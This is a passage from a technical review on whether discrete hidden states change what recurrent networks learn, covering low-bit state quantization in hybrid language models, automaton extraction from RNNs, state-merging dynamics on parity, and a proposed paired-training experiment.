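| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.0005 | 0.0039 | 0.825 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 0.0006 | 0.0105 | 0.763 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 0.0005 | 0.0046 | 0.056 |

Rounding each number in the state to eight bits did almost no harm here, but long answers were more sensitive. Qwen's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 82.3% to 79.5%, while its accuracy on shorter school problems didn't fall. Rounding to four bits can do more harm than regularly erasing the state. In *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), resetting one model's state to zero every 64 tokens raised the loss by 0.373 nats. All seven existing four-bit methods in the comparison raised it by more, although the paper's own method raised it by only 0.086.

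Repeated rounding causes the loss of accuracy. If each step adds an error of at most $e$ and multiplies the earlier error by $\alpha < 1$, the total can reach $e/(1-\alpha)$. This is $10e$ for $\alpha = 0.9$ and $100e$ for $\alpha = 0.99$, so the parts of the state with the longest memory can accumulate the most error. When Nazari and colleagues gave six bits to the half of the state that decayed most slowly and four to the rest, the loss increase for Qwen fell from 0.825 to 0.006.

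A network trained with discrete states doesn't have this problem, because its weights have adapted to the rounded values. Nazari and colleagues suggest including rounding in training but don't test it.

Their method doesn't produce readable automata either. A state of 10,000 four-bit numbers has $2^{40,000}$ possible values, and the attention layers keep a separate memory that grows with the text. The best results also used random rounding, which prevents errors from building up in one direction but means the same state and input can lead to different next states.

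Reducing the precision of the weights does not by itself make the state finite, since a network with binary weights can still have a real-valued state. *Learning Recurrent Binary/Ternary Weights* (2018) trained LSTMs of this kind. When Nazari and colleagues reduced Qwen's weights from eight bits to four and kept the state at full precision, its mathematics score fell from 82.1% to 73.5%.

Older experiments lowered the precision of weights and activations together, so their results don't isolate the effect of low-precision activations. *Effective Quantization Methods for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) trained LSTMs this way on the Penn Treebank. Perplexity was 109 at 32 bits, 114 at four bits and 152 at two. With one-bit weights and two-bit activations, it was 257 with one rounding method, and training diverged with another. *Alternating Multi-bit Quantization for Recurrent Neural Networks*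 (2018) reported that an LSTM with three-bit weights and activations could slightly outperform a full-precision one.

### Where discrete states improve accuracy

Discrete states can raise accuracy when a task has few true states, because they remove details that the network might otherwise overfit. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), a robot has to push a block into three goal regions in any order without repeating one. It needs to remember which of the eight possible combinations of goals it has already reached. An LSTM summarizes the robot's past, and a codebook with 128 entries converts the summary into a discrete code for the part that chooses actions. The robot succeeded in 94% of 50 trials with the codebook and 60% without it. The researchers attribute the difference to the robot relying on details of individual demonstrations when it had no codebook.

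The LSTM still carries a continuous state, so the system's codes aren't enough to convert it exactly into an automaton. Li and colleagues showed this problem with a GRU on a task that requires two bits of memory. A discrete code read from the GRU's hidden state contained only 1.06 bits, because the GRU kept the rest in its continuous state.

Discrete states also help when test inputs are longer than those in training, because they cannot drift. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) applies this idea to a recurrent transformer by converting its state to discrete symbols after every step. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained networks to imitate classic algorithms using only predefined states. The networks achieved perfect test scores, and their design made it possible to prove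 them correct on any input. But the training data included the algorithms' state transitions, so the networks didn't have to discover the states themselves.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) argues that simple changes to training are enough for ordinary recurrent models to handle longer inputs, without discrete states. The translation experiment offered little opportunity for either advantage of discrete states, because the training and test sentences had the same length limit and translation has no known small set of states.

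## What ordinary recurrent networks learn, and whether discrete training changes it

An automaton extracted exactly from a discretely trained network describes that network, but it may not describe the network that ordinary training would have produced. In experiments on regular languages, ordinary networks often come close to building an automaton by themselves. Whether they do, and how many states they use, depends on the initial weights, the amount of data and the length of training.

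### Parity without any constraint

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained an Elman network with 100 ReLU units on parity to see how an automaton can form during ordinary training. The training set contained every string of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 in all. They used plain gradient descent on the squared error, with no regularization and no restriction on the hidden states.

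They extracted an automaton after every epoch. They treated each training string's hidden state as an automaton state, and merged two states if the distance between them was below 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation. At first the automaton had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs, because the small initial weights gave most strings nearly the same hidden state. It then grew into a complete tree in which every training string had its own state. This tree memorizes the training set and defines no output for longer strings.

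As the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. The automaton became finite once every transition led to an existing state, and the error on longer strings then dropped simultaneously for every length tested. The network stayed accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in its training set.

The final automaton had far more than two states, but minimization reduced it to the two-state DFA for parity. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the merging was not a side effect of all the states moving closer together.

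### Why hidden states merge

Some pairs of strings, such as 1 and 100 in parity, require the same answer after every possible continuation. If the network classifies the first string correctly and the second wrongly, gradient descent can reduce the error by moving the second string's hidden state towards the first's. Because the output changes continuously with the hidden state, this also moves the second string's output towards the correct answer.

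Van Rossem and Saxe turn this idea into a model of two nearby hidden states. They let both vectors move freely and treat the rest of the network as a smooth function from hidden state to output, with one such function for each of the $N$ continuations in the training data. After a linear approximation, they can solve for the squared distance at which the two states end up:

$$d^2_{\text{final}} = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}, \qquad A = d_0^2 - c\,s, \qquad B^2 = c\,g.$$

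Here $d_0$ is the initial distance, and $s$ is the average squared difference between the two states' initial outputs, divided by $d_0^2$. The term $g$ is the average squared difference between the correct outputs. The factor $c$ is $N$ times the ratio of the hidden states' learning rate to that of the output functions.

If the two strings require different answers after some continuation, $B$ is positive and the states stay apart. If they always require the same answers, $B$ is zero, and the final squared distance is $A$ when $A$ is positive and 0 when $A$ is negative. For example, let $d_0^2 = 0.04$ and $c\,s = 0.10$, so that $A = -0.06$. The two states merge if $B = 0$, but move apart to a squared distance of 0.074 if $B = 0.1$.

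The model also suggests when merging is possible. Let $G < 1$ be the factor by which the initial weights shrink distances at each step, $m$ the length of the shorter string, and $n$ the length of the shortest continuation. Two strings that always require the same answers merge if

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data the shortest continuation is the empty one, so $n = 0$ and the right-hand side is $N/G^m$. Small initial weights, long strings and plenty of data all make merging easier. A longer string has fewer continuations in the training set, about half as many for each extra symbol. But the initial weights in this experiment shrink distances roughly tenfold or more per step, so $1/G^m$ grows much faster than $N$ falls.

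The final automaton has extra states because short strings do not meet the condition and keep their own states, even after longer strings have merged. Some longer strings also failed to merge, possibly because their hidden states never came close enough during training.

The tree phase has a separate explanation. The network applies the same weights $n$ times to a string of $n$ symbols, so the hidden states of longer strings move faster during training. Two states that will eventually merge can first move apart because one moves faster than the other. In the experiment, this happened more often when the two strings had very different lengths.

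All 103,460 merged pairs required the same answers after every continuation, which makes the automaton correct for strings of any length. Each of its states contains strings of only one parity, so each transition leads to a state with the right parity.

### When ordinary training memorizes instead

Van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the size of the training set. Every network learned its training strings, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50%, which is chance, to 100% once the initial weights were small enough and the training set large enough. At this boundary, the structure inside the networks also changed from a tree to a finite automaton.

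Similar behavior appeared with tanh units and on random regular tasks with up to seven states. Merging also occurred when the output function had a jump, although training was noisier. The mechanism might therefore also operate in thresholded networks, although a threshold puts the jump in the recurrent state rather than in the output function.

The model leaves out regularization, noise and interactions among more than two states. Extraction also remains inexact, because the distance between two merging states decays exponentially during training without reaching zero, and the experiment counts states as equal when they are close. The test on 10,000 symbols is strong evidence that these small differences do no harm, since a single wrong step would spoil the task.

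### Hidden states keep changing after accuracy stops

Merging can continue long after a network has learned its task. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* trained Elman networks with 100 tanh units on the Tomita languages, using 100,000 strings of 100 symbols with a label after every symbol. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on development strings within two epochs, and training continued for about 20 more.

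The extraction method starts from a tree of strings and merges two nodes if the network classifies them the same way and their hidden vectors point in almost the same direction. On languages 1 to 6, the number of states before minimization tended to fall as training continued, with some sudden jumps upward. On language 6, extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 epochs of training than after two, although accuracy was perfect at both points. Language 7 did not show the same steady simplification.

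Networks trained in the ordinary way for 2 epochs and for 20 epochs have the same test score but different numbers of hidden states, so the choice of when to stop training affects any comparison with a discrete network. One explanation the paper offers is that the weights keep growing, which saturates the tanh units and brings the network closer to a finite automaton.

Muškardin and colleagues measured a related change in their study of regular languages. They defined the ambiguity of a cluster of hidden states as the entropy of the correct DFA states its members belonged to, scaled from 0 for a pure cluster to 1 for an even mixture. In the training runs they followed, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. When a network kept its accuracy on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, ambiguity stayed constant.

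Among the network designs, GRUs gave the cleanest clusters. In 88% of the GRU experiments, two different linear classifiers each separated the hidden states perfectly by DFA state. Elman networks with ReLU units gave the most ambiguous clusters on average, possibly because ReLU units have no upper limit at which states can collect. The merging in the parity experiment therefore occurred in a design that does not favor clean clusters.

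Muškardin and colleagues also tested whether the starting weights matter. They built tanh networks by hand from the correct DFAs, added noise to the weights, and retrained the networks until they were perfectly accurate again. K-means with eight clusters per DFA state then found pure clusters in 90 of the 95 networks, compared with 58% of those trained from random weights. The comparison favors the hand-built networks, because the others included several designs and were not all perfectly accurate. Clusters in the hand-built networks also seemed to lie closer together, which suggests that retraining preserved some of their original structure.

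### Groups of states that a decoder cannot separate

Other evidence suggests that ordinary networks sometimes learn less than the full automaton. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 random regular languages, each with a minimal DFA of up to 14 states. For each network they trained a decoder, a classifier that predicts the DFA's current state from the network's hidden state.

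The decoders were generally not very accurate, and they got worse as the DFAs grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. The researchers then merged DFA states two at a time, always choosing the merger that raised the decoder's accuracy most. A few mergers usually brought the accuracy to 90%. The researchers concluded that the networks represent "superstates", each covering a small group of DFA states.

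Some of the groups are easy to interpret. In a language of simple email addresses, two of the first states to merge both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the states that merged tended to be at the same position in the string.

A superstate cannot fully describe a network that has learned its language. No two states of the smallest DFA are equivalent, so a network with exactly the same hidden state for two of them would misclassify some string. Either the networks made such errors, or they encoded the distinction in a form that the decoders did not recover.

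The amount of training data may explain part of the result. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 strings per language. Muškardin and colleagues used 50,000 and trained each network until it was perfect on validation strings for three epochs in a row, though some runs did not reach this point. In their experiments, a linear classifier separated all the DFA states perfectly in 91% of the networks. The languages and network sizes also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if an ordinary network has learned superstates, a correct automaton from a discrete network would not reveal the ordinary network's mistakes.

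### What a robust network must have in common with an automaton

Casey's 1996 theorem limits how different two networks can be if both robustly recognize the same regular language. Recognition is robust when small disturbances to the hidden state don't change the answers. Such a network must divide its hidden-state space into separate regions that correspond to the states of the smallest DFA for the language. Each region has a nonempty interior, which leaves room for the disturbances.

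The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* gives a set of conditions based on this result. If $X_q$ is the region for DFA state $q$ and $f_a$ is the network's update on symbol $a$, then

$$f_a(X_q) \subseteq X_{\delta(q,a)}$$

for every state and symbol. The start vector must lie in the region for the start state, and the output must be right throughout each region.

The interval check for DOLCE is a one-dimensional case of these conditions. The conditions guarantee that a network agrees exactly with a DFA, even if it visits infinitely many hidden states. Enumerating its hidden states would then never finish, so someone has to find the regions and prove that they meet the conditions.

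A small network for binary addition shows what such a proof looks like. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained Elman networks with two tanh units to add binary numbers, one pair of bits at a time from the least significant end. The hidden states were unconstrained. The loss was zero whenever the network gave the correct bit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and it penalized probabilities outside that range. Trained on all 256 sums of two four-bit numbers, one network reached zero loss after 8,717 epochs.

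Anselmi then simplified the trained weights by hand. The simplified network carries all its information between steps in one number, $Z = -0.4h_1 - 0.25h_2$. Values from −0.058 to 0.015 stand for a carry of 0, and values from 0.21 to 0.283 for a carry of 1. The table shows where the network maps each interval.

| Carry before | Number of 1s in the input pair | Z afterwards | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|
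| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | 1 |

Every range lies inside the correct interval, so the carry stays correct for numbers of any length. A similar check covers the output bit. Each range also leaves a margin, so the result still holds if the weights change slightly.

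The proof applies to the simplified weights, but Anselmi also tested the original trained networks on all sums of numbers with up to 14 bits and on long random inputs, and found no errors. The paper argues that the standard cross-entropy loss prevents this kind of stability because it keeps changing the weights even once every answer is correct. But the parity network generalized to inputs of 10,000 symbols with an ordinary squared error, so an unusual loss is not always necessary.

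### Four meanings of "the same solution"

The claim that discrete training exposes the ordinary solution can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest form of agreement between the two networks is giving the same answers on test data, which is little evidence that they agree on other strings. For example, a parity network whose states form a tree and one whose states form a finite automaton agree on every string of up to ten symbols, but at 100 symbols the tree network is at chance and the automaton network is perfect.

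A stronger claim is that they give the same answers on all strings. A finite test settles this for two automata with $k_1$ and $k_2$ states, because they agree on all strings if they agree on every string of up to $k_1 + k_2 - 2$ symbols. An ordinary network has no known number of states, so the test applies only after someone has proved the network equivalent to an automaton.

An ordinary network and a discrete one can also share the same minimal automaton. If both are exactly equivalent to automata, this only means that they recognize the same language, because a language determines its smallest DFA. But extraction can be inexact. The DFAs that Omlin and Giles extracted were much more accurate on long strings than the networks they came from. The two networks could therefore yield the same extracted DFA and still disagree on many strings.

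The strongest claim is that both networks use the same internal mechanism. Agreement on every string doesn't establish this, as a second task from Anselmi shows. To control multiplication, a network reads one bit at a time and must output two signals, the bit itself and a constant 1. One trained controller has recurrent weights as large as 1.16, so its hidden state depends on earlier bits, but both of its outputs are provably always correct. Another controller, written by hand, has no recurrent weights and computes its only varying unit from the current bit alone, as $\tanh(2x_t - 1)$. Both controllers correspond to the same one-state Mealy machine despite this difference in mechanism.

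### Exposure or change

If ordinary training already brings equivalent states together, and continues to do so after accuracy reaches 100%, a discreteness constraint may only complete the merging and expose an automaton that was already forming. Casey's theorem supports this at a coarse level, because a robust ordinary network and a robust discrete network for the same language must both have a region for each state of the smallest DFA. The noise-trained networks of Oliva and Lago-Fernández also fit this view, since their automaton states appeared without any quantization of the hidden layer.

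But this argument holds only if the ordinary network has become robust, and many have not. Networks that drift give different answers from a discrete network on long strings, so the two share a solution only in the sense that they agree on short strings. There is also evidence that the networks differ internally. Rounding an ordinary network for Tomita 4 lowered its training accuracy to 85%, and adding centroids to an LSTM appears to move its memory for brackets into the cell state.

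The argument that discrete training changes what a network learns is strongest when the ordinary network memorizes. A tree that stores every binary string of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states, counting the empty string. A network with 50 centroids cannot represent this tree once hardened, and neither can one with four binary units. Any automaton with at most ten states that classifies all these strings correctly must compute parity for every length, because if it differed from the two-state parity automaton, it would do so on some string of at most $10 + 2 - 2 = 10$ symbols. A discrete network this small can therefore fit the data only by learning the general rule, whereas an ordinary network with large initial weights can fit its training strings without learning any rule.

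Tasks that no finite automaton can solve lead to the same conclusion. Without noise, the Elman networks and GRUs in Merrill's experiment learned to count by a method that requires an unlimited number of hidden states. A discrete network cannot reproduce that method, however it is trained.

On present evidence, it is plausible that discrete training exposes what an ordinary network has already learned only if that network has merged its states and remains accurate on long strings. In those cases, discrete training probably recovers the same language and the same broad division of the hidden-state space. Nothing yet shows that it recovers the same redundant states or the same way of computing the transitions. When the ordinary network drifts, memorizes or counts, discrete training produces a different and often better solution.

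### An experiment that could decide

To test directly whether discrete training changes what a network learns, one could train pairs of networks from the same initial weights. The binary-unit design of Zeng and colleagues suits this test because the threshold adds no parameters. One network in each pair would pass on its sigmoid values, and the other would pass on thresholded copies. Both would train on the same strings in the same order and follow the same stopping rule, such as stopping once the network classifies every training string correctly.

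Two ordinary runs may reach different solutions, so each pair also needs a control, a second ordinary network with the same initial weights but a different order of training strings. The threshold has changed the outcome only if the discrete network differs from its ordinary counterpart by more than the two ordinary networks differ from each other.

The training data should allow more than one rule, because if they determine the language completely, two successful networks will agree regardless of their internal workings. For example, if no training string contains more than three 1s, "an odd number of 1s" and "exactly one or three 1s" fit the data equally well, but only the first rule accepts 11111. A pair of networks that consistently learned the same rule would be evidence for exposure, provided that networks with other initial weights sometimes learned the other one.

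An experimenter could look for disagreements between the two networks by enumerating the discrete network's exact automaton and testing it against the ordinary network with the search method of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav. The search should cover every transition at several string lengths, which random strings may not do. Disagreements only on long strings, with no clear pattern, would suggest drift, while disagreements on short strings that follow a different rule would show that the two networks had learned different languages.

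An ordinary network and a discrete network that always give the same answers may still compute them differently. To test this, the experimenter could label each string with the discrete network's state before minimization, then check whether a linear decoder can recover those labels from the ordinary network's hidden state. If the decoder can distinguish even states that minimization would merge, the two networks make some of the same unnecessary distinctions. Because a decoder can also pick up information that the network never uses, the experimenter could then take two strings that lead to the same state in the discrete network, swap their hidden states in the ordinary network, and feed both the same further input. If the answers change, the ordinary network depends on a distinction that the discrete one does not make.

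A compromise is to train an ordinary network, insert a quantizer that replaces each hidden state with one of finitely many codes, and fine-tune the result. Fine-tuning can still change the solution the ordinary network learned, so the original and quantized networks need the same comparison on strings where they disagree.
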